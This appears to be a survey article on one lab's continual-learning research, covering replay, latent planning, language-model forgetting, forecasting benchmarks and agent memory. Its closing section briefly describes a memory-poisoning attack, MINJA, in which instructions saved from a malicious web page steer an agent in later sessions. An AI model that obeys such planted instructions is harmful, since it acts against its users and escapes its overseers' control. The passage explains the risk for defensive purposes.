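PooDLe and Midway Network learn from naturalistic video in the i.i.d. way, drawing pairs of frames from across the collection and going through it many times. In *Memory Storyboard*, Yang and Ren (2025) tried a harder setting, where a network starts from scratch and receives the frames of a long video once, in order.

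One of the two video streams was 221 hours of head-camera video from a single child, recorded when the child was 6 to 32 months old. It's part of SAYCam, a dataset of recordings from three children. The other was KrishnaCam, 70 hours of video from nine months of a graduate student's life. The system could store at most 10,000 or 50,000 frames for replay, and even the larger limit is 0.27% of the child's 18.2 million frames.

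Replay was essential. With SimCLR, a standard self-supervised method, a network that learned from the child's video without replay reached 2.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 30.4% for i.i.d. training. One reason is forgetting. Another is that SimCLR pushes the representations of different images apart, even when they are neighbouring frames that look nearly identical. If the child looks at the same toy for half a minute, the network learns to tell hundreds of images of it from each other.

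Memory Storyboard deals with this by cutting the stream into segments, a little like scenes in a film. A short-term memory holds a sample of recent frames, and the program looks for the boundaries that make frames within each segment most alike:

$$\max_{t_1,\ldots,t_{n-1}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{t_i - t_{i-1}} \sum_{j \le k \,\in\, \text{segment } i} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

$t_i$ is the boundary at the end of segment $i$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely the network's representations of two frames point in the same direction. The program adds boundaries one at a time, each at the best available position. Segments average three minutes by default, so a half-hour video that moves from a desk to a staircase to a street might be split into about ten segments, with some boundaries where the setting changes.

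The segments then serve as labels, so nobody has to annotate the video. If a new segment closely resembles an old one, such as a second visit to the same kitchen, it takes the old label. A much larger long-term memory holds a random sample of all the frames so far, each stored with its segment's label. Each training batch mixes frames from both memories. Alongside its usual self-supervised objective, the network learns to give similar representations to frames from the same segment and different representations to frames from different segments.

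The table shows ImageNet accuracy after training on the child's video. SimSiam, another standard method, pulls versions of the same image together without pushing other images away.

| Method | 10,000 stored frames | 50,000 stored frames |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR with ordinary replay | 20.1% | 23.8% |
| SimCLR with Memory Storyboard | 22.6% | 26.9% |
| SimSiam with ordinary replay | 13.7% | 14.4% |
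| SimSiam with Memory Storyboard | 26.7% | 28.9% |

With 10,000 frames, the best version of Memory Storyboard beat both forms of ordinary replay with 50,000. It also beat i.i.d. training with SimSiam, which reached 20.9%, but the i.i.d. network didn't have the segment objective, so this doesn't show that ordered video is better than shuffled video. I.i.d. training with SimCLR reached 30.4%, still slightly ahead of Memory Storyboard.

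The exact segments may not matter much, since average lengths from one to ten minutes gave accuracies between 38.3% and 39.6% on a smaller version of ImageNet. The mix of old and new frames mattered more. With a small memory, the network began memorising its stored frames, and it eventually did better when more of each batch was recent.

### When replay makes forgetting worse

Ren also co-wrote a proof that replay can backfire. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, studied linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Their model has more weights than any one task can pin down. The data contain no noise, and one setting of the weights, $w^*$, solves every task. On each new task, training moves the weights to the nearest setting that fits the new examples exactly. The error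 in the weights therefore changes as

$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*)$$

where $P_t$ keeps only the part of the error that task $t$ cannot detect. Forgetting is the squared prediction error on earlier tasks.

Suppose the first task has examples A and B and the second has only C. A has nothing in common with C, but B overlaps with both. Learning C then disturbs the model's prediction for B but not for A. Replaying B protects the prediction for B, but fitting B and C together shifts the weights in a different direction, which can disturb the prediction for A.

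Suppose A is $(1, 0, 0)$, B is $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$ and C is $(0, 0, 1)$, with correct answers 0, 0 and 1. A model with weights $(0, 0, 0)$ already gets A and B right. Learning C alone moves the weights to $(0, 0, 1)$, which leaves A correct but makes B wrong by 2/3. Learning C while replaying B moves them to $(-0.8, -0.4, 1)$, which gets B and C right but makes A wrong by 0.8. Replay therefore raises the total squared error on the first task, A and B, from 0.44 to 0.64, even though the weights $(0, -2, 1)$ would get all three right.

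If A appears in nearly every earlier task and B in only one, this exchange is very harmful. Without replay, average forgetting shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows, but replaying B keeps it from shrinking. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that for some pairs of similar tasks, replaying even randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. The danger is in replaying too little, since enough replay eliminates forgetting in this setting.

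*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), which introduced the setting, notes that linear results apply to deep networks in the "kernel regime", where training changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Networks that learn new representations, like the lab's video models, generally leave that regime, so experiments are needed to show whether the results hold for them.

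The experiments in the replay paper are small. A network with one hidden layer showed the same rise and fall in forgetting on data built from the proof. On handwritten digits, a network learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7. Replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay began to help at four examples. When the tasks were to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay helped throughout.

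The proof shows that replay can do harm, but not how often it does. In Memory Storyboard, the network was nearly useless without replay and fairly good with it. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying text that a tiny language model had generated eliminated its forgetting on a sequence of four simple tasks. The proof is more useful as a reason to care about which examples a small memory keeps than as a reason to avoid replay.

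### Straighter paths for planning

A robot also has to use its representations to choose actions. One approach is to learn a world model, in which an encoder turns a camera image into a representation $z$ and a predictor estimates the next $z$ after a given action. To plan, the program predicts the final representation that a sequence of actions would lead to, and adjusts the actions until that prediction is close to the representation of a goal image.

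Planning by reducing distance in representation space works badly if that distance is misleading. Suppose a robot is at one end of a U-shaped corridor and the goal is at the other. The two ends are close together in the picture, so their representations may also be close, but the robot has to move away from the goal to reach it. A planner that tries to reduce the distance will push the robot into the wall.

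As the robot moves, its successive representations trace a path, and the path is curved if the direction of change keeps turning. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, trained the encoder to make these paths straighter. The idea comes from a hypothesis that human vision turns natural video into straighter internal paths. For three successive representations, the method calculates two steps, $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ and $v_{t+1} = z_{t+2} - z_{t+1}$, and adds a penalty for the angle between them:

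$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}\right)$$

The penalty is zero when both steps point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the error in predicting the next representation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the mazes, the distance between representations then closely followed the number of steps needed to reach the goal, even though the training data contained only inefficient routes.

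Straighter paths also make it easier to improve a plan by gradient descent. The planning loss is like a valley, and if it is much steeper in one direction than another, a step small enough for the steep direction makes little progress in the flat one. The ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature is the condition number, $\kappa$. For a simplified model with linear dynamics, $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$, where $a_t$ is the action, Wang, Bounou and colleagues proved that

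$$\kappa \le \kappa(B)^2 \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps in the plan, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much $A$ changes the representation when there is no action. With five steps, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the factor on the right from about 140 to about 5.

The actual predictor isn't linear, so the planning tests matter more than the theorem. The tests used three simulated navigation tasks and PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The baseline, DINO-WM, plans with the frozen features of a general-purpose image network. The table shows success rates when the program planned all its actions in advance, with goals up to 25 steps away.

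| Task | DINO-WM | With a trained layer that compresses the features | With the trained layer and straightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.7% | 80.0% | 90.7% |
| U-shaped maze | 35.3% | 44.0% | 94.0% |
| Medium maze | 40.8% | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| PushT | 56.0% | 70.0% | 77.3% |

The total gain over DINO-WM is 21 to 59 percentage points, but much of it comes from training the extra layer. Straightening itself added 50 points in the U-shaped maze and 7 to 11 elsewhere. When the program replanned after every step, the success rate with straightening was 100% on the first two tasks, 98.7% in the medium maze and 85.3% on PushT.

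Longer plans were harder. With replanning and goals 50 steps away, straightening raised success in the medium maze from 72.0% to 88.0%, but it made no clear difference on PushT (26.7% without it, 24.0% with). Prediction errors build up over a long plan, and a straighter path doesn't remove them. The method also treats the distance from A to B as equal to the distance from B to A, which is wrong for actions that are hard to undo, such as knocking over a glass.

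Later findings are mixed on how much straightness matters. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports that adding the penalty to another world model, LeWorldModel, improved planning, most clearly on a cube-moving task and a two-room navigation task. But in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), LeWorldModel planned less successfully on a cube-moving task despite having the straightest paths of the models compared. Straight paths don't guarantee that a representation contains the information the planner needs.

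### Does a child's view teach physics?

The lab assumes that machines can learn well from ordinary experience. Work on the SAYCam dataset gives this some support. In 2024 Ren, Lake and colleagues trained video models on a child's head-camera recordings from the dataset, and related models have learned useful representations of objects from the same source. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues tested whether such footage also teaches basic physics, such as the fact that objects don't vanish when something blocks the view. Infants show that they know this before their first birthday.

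They trained V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video, on all 472 hours of SAYCam. They then tested it on IntPhys2, a set of paired simulated videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one. A model gets a pair right if its prediction error, or "surprise", is higher on average for the impossible video. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

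| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mixed video, over 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Neither the child's-eye video nor thousands of times more video from other sources helped. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of visual data may not be enough for current architectures. They suggest adding information about the child's movements, since children may learn physics partly by acting and seeing what happens. BabyView, a newer head-camera dataset, includes accelerometer readings that could supply some of that information.

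But the result is a weak test of the premise. Every model scored near chance, so the benchmark can't show whether one kind of video is better than another. Su and colleagues also found that the surprise scores for possible and impossible videos were very similar, so noise could easily determine which average was higher. And 472 hours, spread over three children, is far less than any child sees by the age at which infants pass such tests in the lab.

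A June 2026 paper, *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, adds language to learning from video recorded from a child's point of view. It probably comes from Ren's lab, since it acknowledges the same NYU–KAIST award and Korean government grant as the straightening paper and builds on the same line of research as Memory Storyboard.

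## How does the lab study language models that keep learning?

Developers also usually train language models on shuffled documents, showing each document only once. A person's experience is more repetitive. Most mornings, a person showers, eats breakfast and travels to work in much the same order. Ren and his colleagues have studied what happens when a language model's training has more of this structure, and how to teach a model something new after its main training.

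### Recovering a document before it returns

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned language models on news articles in a fixed, repeating order. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models whose original training data did not include these articles. In the main experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter model for 10 gradient steps on each of 100 articles in turn, and went through the full sequence five times.

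Training on article 1 lowered the model's loss on it, and training on the next articles raised the loss again, which is ordinary catastrophic forgetting. In the second round, however, the loss on article 1 peaked at around article 60 and then started to fall. By the time the model returned to article 1, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the articles in each round.

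They measure it with a recovery score:

$$RS = \frac{l_{\max} - l_{\text{before}}}{l_{\max} - l_{\text{after}}}$$

Here $l_{\text{after}}$ is the loss just after training on an article, $l_{\max}$ is the highest value it then reaches, and $l_{\text{before}}$ is the loss just before the article returns. If the loss is 1 after training, climbs to 3 and drops to 1.8 before the article returns, the score is 1.2/2, or 0.6.

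Larger models recovered more, with a sharp jump between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models that started from random weights also showed the effect, though less strongly, so it doesn't require earlier training. The effect was stronger when the model took more steps on each article and weaker when the articles were longer, which suggests that a model can anticipate an article only after learning it well.

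The model trains on one article at a time, so it can't learn directly that one follows another. Yang and colleagues think it instead learns similar representations of neighbouring articles. In support of this, they found that training on an article improved the model's performance on the one before it nearly as much as on the one after.

They reproduced the effect in a toy model. Each document is a fixed list of numbers $x_i$, which a slowly changing matrix $P$ turns into a position $Px_i$. A fast-changing vector $w$ has to match that position, and in the simplest version the loss is

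$$\ell_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert P x_i - w \rVert^2$$

At each step, $P$ changes slightly to bring $Px_i$ closer to $w$, and then $w$ jumps to $Px_i$. Since $w$ starts each step at the previous document's position, the change in $P$ pulls each document towards the one before it. Over many rounds the documents end up in a circle, in order, and $w$ moves round it, getting further from each document for half a round and then closer again. The weights in Pythia's last layer traced a similar path, with one full turn per round.

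The toy model doesn't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in the image models Yang and colleagues also tested. The practical benefit is uncertain too. In later rounds, the billion-parameter model's average loss on the article it was about to train on was 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling. But the articles were repeated exactly, and the effect weakened when the researchers hid some of the words or shifted the passage, which are smaller changes than those in a real morning routine.

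### New words and tasks without new weights

Two of the lab's other methods teach a language model from a few examples and leave its original weights alone.

CoLLEGe, which Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024), in *CoLLEGe*, introduced, is for new words. A language model has an embedding, or list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. CoLLEGe produces an embedding for an unfamiliar word from a few sentences that use it:

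1. Replace the word with a blank in each sentence.
2. Run each sentence through RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in blanks, and then through a small trainable layer.
3. Average the output within each sentence and then across sentences.
4. Convert the average into two embeddings, one for reading the word and one for writing it, and add them to the main model's vocabulary.

As with the prototype for a garlic press, the system can update the average with a new sentence even if it hasn't kept the old ones. To train the method, Teehan and colleagues treated ordinary words as new. The generated embedding had to help the frozen main model predict another passage containing the word. They also included passages without the word, so that the model would learn when not to use the word.

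The researchers tested CoLLEGe on 44 fill-in-the-blank questions from a preparation book for the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. Each answer option was a word unknown to the model, given with example sentences. With one sentence per option, the main model, LLaMA-2 7B, answered 35.0% of the questions correctly using CoLLEGe and 13.9% when it had the sentences in its prompt instead. It scored 75% with the real words, so the new embeddings were still much worse than ordinary ones. They often capture a word's general topic but miss the details. For example, from a sentence about a therapist treating migraines, the model defined "acupressure" as a substance that heals or soothes part of the body.

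Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, worked on learning whole tasks. When a model reads examples in its prompt, it stores numbers called keys and values for each piece of text, and it consults them when it answers. In ordinary in-context learning, it computes them once. Context Tuning uses them as a starting point and improves them by gradient descent:

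$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i} -\log p(y_i \mid \Theta^{-i}, x_i)$$

$\Theta$ is the full set of keys and values. For each example, the model has to produce the answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ using $\Theta^{-i}$, which leaves out the keys and values that came from that example so that the model can't just copy the answer.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, this method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 50.4% to 57.9% with ten examples per task. Test-time training, which uses the examples to change the model's weights, reached 57.8% but took twice as long.

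### Forgetting unsafe examples

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its old customer-service conversations, and some of them are abusive. The chatbot may learn the abuse along with the product information. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) simulated this with LLaMA-7B and several sizes of GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model on safe examples, then on a mixture that stood in for the company's data, and then on safe examples again. By default, half of the mixture was unsafe, and the rest was safe examples and ordinary tasks such as answering questions about a passage. They ran separate experiments on social stereotypes, toxic language and harmful chatbot answers.

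The mixture quickly undid the original safety training, and the second round of safe examples quickly restored it. But the second round also made the models forget some of the useful material. Zhao and colleagues measured this for each training example as

$$r = s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}$$

where $s$ is the word overlap between the model's output and the text it had learned, before and after the second round of safety training.

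The larger models forgot unsafe examples much more than the rest of the mixture. The smallest model, with 334 million parameters, showed no such difference. This is probably because safe examples directly contradict unsafe ones but have little to do with other examples, such as a question about a history passage, and larger models are better at telling these meanings apart. The difference disappeared when the safe examples dealt with a different kind of risk from the unsafe ones, which supports this explanation.

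Zhao and colleagues used the difference to build a data filter, ForgetFilter:

1. Save a copy of the safe model.
2. Fine-tune the model on the company's data.
3. Fine-tune it on safe examples for 1,000 steps.
4. Discard every company example with a forgetting score above 0.1.
5. Go back to the saved copy and fine-tune it on the remaining data.

Like Ren's earlier method for reweighting examples, this one uses a trusted set to judge the rest of the data. The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B when the unsafe examples were toxic. The task score measures how well the model's answers to reading questions match the correct ones.

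| Protection | Toxicity | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 76.6 |
| Safety training afterwards | 0.05 | 68.1 |
| Safe examples mixed in (replay) | 0.43 | 76.2 |
| A prompt asking the model to avoid unsafe output | 0.29 | 76.4 |
| ForgetFilter | 0.11 | 77.8 |

Safety training afterwards gave the lowest toxicity but lowered the task score by more than eight points. ForgetFilter removed most of the toxicity without lowering the task score.

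The effects of safety training also didn't last. When Zhao and colleagues alternately trained a model on stereotyped and safe data, it became biased again as soon as the stereotypes returned, and more biased over repeated rounds. The safety training had apparently suppressed the stereotypes the model had learned without erasing them. Filtering the data kept the bias much lower throughout.

The filter can only catch the kinds of harm that its safe examples cover, and a company often won't know in advance what is wrong with its data. It was also less accurate at spotting harmful answers than at spotting stereotypes, and Zhao and colleagues had no automatic way to check whether removing those answers made the final model safer. The filter only helps if whoever runs the fine-tuning wants to use it, so someone who has the model's weights and wants a harmful model can skip it.

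### Predicting the next day's news

A model can also fall behind because the world changes while its weights stay the same. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduces a benchmark, Daily Oracle, to measure this. For each day, a program picks six news articles, three at random and three on popular topics. One language model summarises what was new in each article, and a stronger one writes two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions that the article answers. The questions are worded as if written before the article came out, for example, which state will have the country's second known human case of bird flu.

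A language model then gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it was unknowable before publication. Questions need at least 13 of the 14 points to be kept. Dai and colleagues asked four people to score 60 questions the same way, and the four people's consensus matched the model's decision to keep or reject a question 85% of the time. This is a fairly weak check, because the four people agreed only modestly with one another.

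The study used 31,510 questions from 2020 to 2024. The table shows how accurately three models answered the multiple-choice questions without access to any articles. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Training data ends | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
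| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

A model may have memorized the answers to questions from before its cutoff, the date its training data end, but it has to forecast the answers to later ones, so some drop in accuracy is unavoidable. The drop was gradual. Accuracy began to fall before the cutoff, probably because the training data contained less about recent events, and kept falling for months afterwards. For GPT-4 and Claude, the fall sped up soon after the cutoff, but some other models showed no clear change.

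Dai and colleagues then gave the models the five most relevant articles from an archive, all published before the day of the answer. Recent articles helped. They also made one model, Mixtral, refuse to answer less often, and refusals had counted as errors. But articles from before its cutoff sometimes made Llama 3 8B less accurate. Accuracy also still declined over the years, no matter how recent the articles were.

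Even when the models received the article containing the answer, most became somewhat less accurate on questions about later events, although the best scores were around 90%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations were out of date and that developers need to keep training the models. A simpler possible explanation is that a model can use both the article and its memory of the event to answer an old question, but has only the article for a new one. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

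### How good are the questions, and the forecasters?

Questions written from later news favour things that happened over things that didn't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down in 2024. A forecaster in early 2024 could reasonably have asked about its revenue in late 2025, but a program that generates questions from 2025 news would be unlikely to produce that question, because few articles would mention the company. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also note that the wrong answers in their multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote, may be too implausible.

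Some of the questions require little real forecasting. One published example asks how many US states the April 2024 total solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers had worked out long before.

Daily Oracle does avoid leaks from search engines. Even with a date limit, a search can reveal later events, because publishers update old articles and later events affect how results are ranked. To avoid such leaks, the question generator described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses fixed monthly snapshots of the news. It also asks for short written answers, so it doesn't need to invent answer options.

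Forecasting systems have improved greatly since Dai and colleagues ran their tests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench.

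Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. Less is known about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The best systems are mostly recent models inside specialised forecasting software, so we can't infer from their success how well an old model would keep up with the news.

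### Does learning have to happen in the weights?

Some agents in 2026 learn a great deal while their weights stay fixed. In one task, the note-keeping robot agent in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* had to place a mahjong tile at the end of a row. It compared a failed attempt with a successful one, worked out that the tile had to be the right way up, and wrote down how to tell. In one more round of practice, it also learned when to open its gripper. Its success rate on new layouts was then 100%, up from 10%.

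Practicing each of 42 tasks raised the agent's success rate from 26.4% to 84.1%, although this figure uses the best of five practice runs per task. In a test closer to continual learning, the agent attempted each task once, in random order, and kept only general lessons. Its success rate rose to 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve, which it had not yet tried, rose from 24% to 47%, and later tasks did not erase the earlier gains.

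*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* makes the case for changing the weights with a theorem about combining ideas. Suppose an agent knows $k$ concepts and has to learn a rule for combining any two of them. It stores worked examples, but its frozen model gets only a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of unfamiliar pairs right. To reach accuracy $1-\delta$ overall, the number of stored examples must be at least

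$$n \ge \frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\cdot\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60% of unfamiliar pairs right, the agent needs about 3,700 stored examples to reach 90% accuracy overall. A system that learns the rule in its weights could need far fewer if the rule is simple enough and the training method suits it.

The advantage depends on $\bar\alpha$. The paper acknowledges that if the agent can write the rule down and the model can follow it, $\bar\alpha$ approaches 1 and the advantage disappears. The robot's notes seem to have worked this way, since they helped it with tasks it had never tried. The paper has no experiment comparing the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power.

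*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on sequences of professional assignments. The best agent passed only 47.7% of the levels. All the agents tested had frozen weights, so the results don't show whether updating the weights would have raised the score.

So agents seem able to learn from experience without changing their weights. Notes work well when a lesson is short enough to write down and the agent can tell when it applies. Changing the weights may still be better for knowledge that is hard to state or look up, such as the many small changes that years of news bring.

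### Aligning a model that keeps changing

Either kind of learning makes it harder to keep an AI system safe. In a talk first given in 2025, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan points out that many methods for aligning and evaluating models assume a single base model that doesn't change. Developers typically train a model to behave well, test it and release it. If it keeps learning after release, the test results apply only to an earlier version. In a small example of this, Zhao and colleagues found that a model that had just gone through safety training became biased again after more fine-tuning.

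The problem remains when the weights are fixed, because an agent's notes can also change its behaviour. If an agent saves text from a malicious web page, instructions in that text can affect later sessions. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* cites an attack called MINJA that planted such instructions 98.2% of the time. People can read and delete notes, but a bad lesson in the weights is harder to find and remove. The paper therefore recommends that developers keep old versions of a model, record where each new lesson came from, and block any update that makes the model less safe or less capable. Nobody has yet shown that these controls work reliably at scale.
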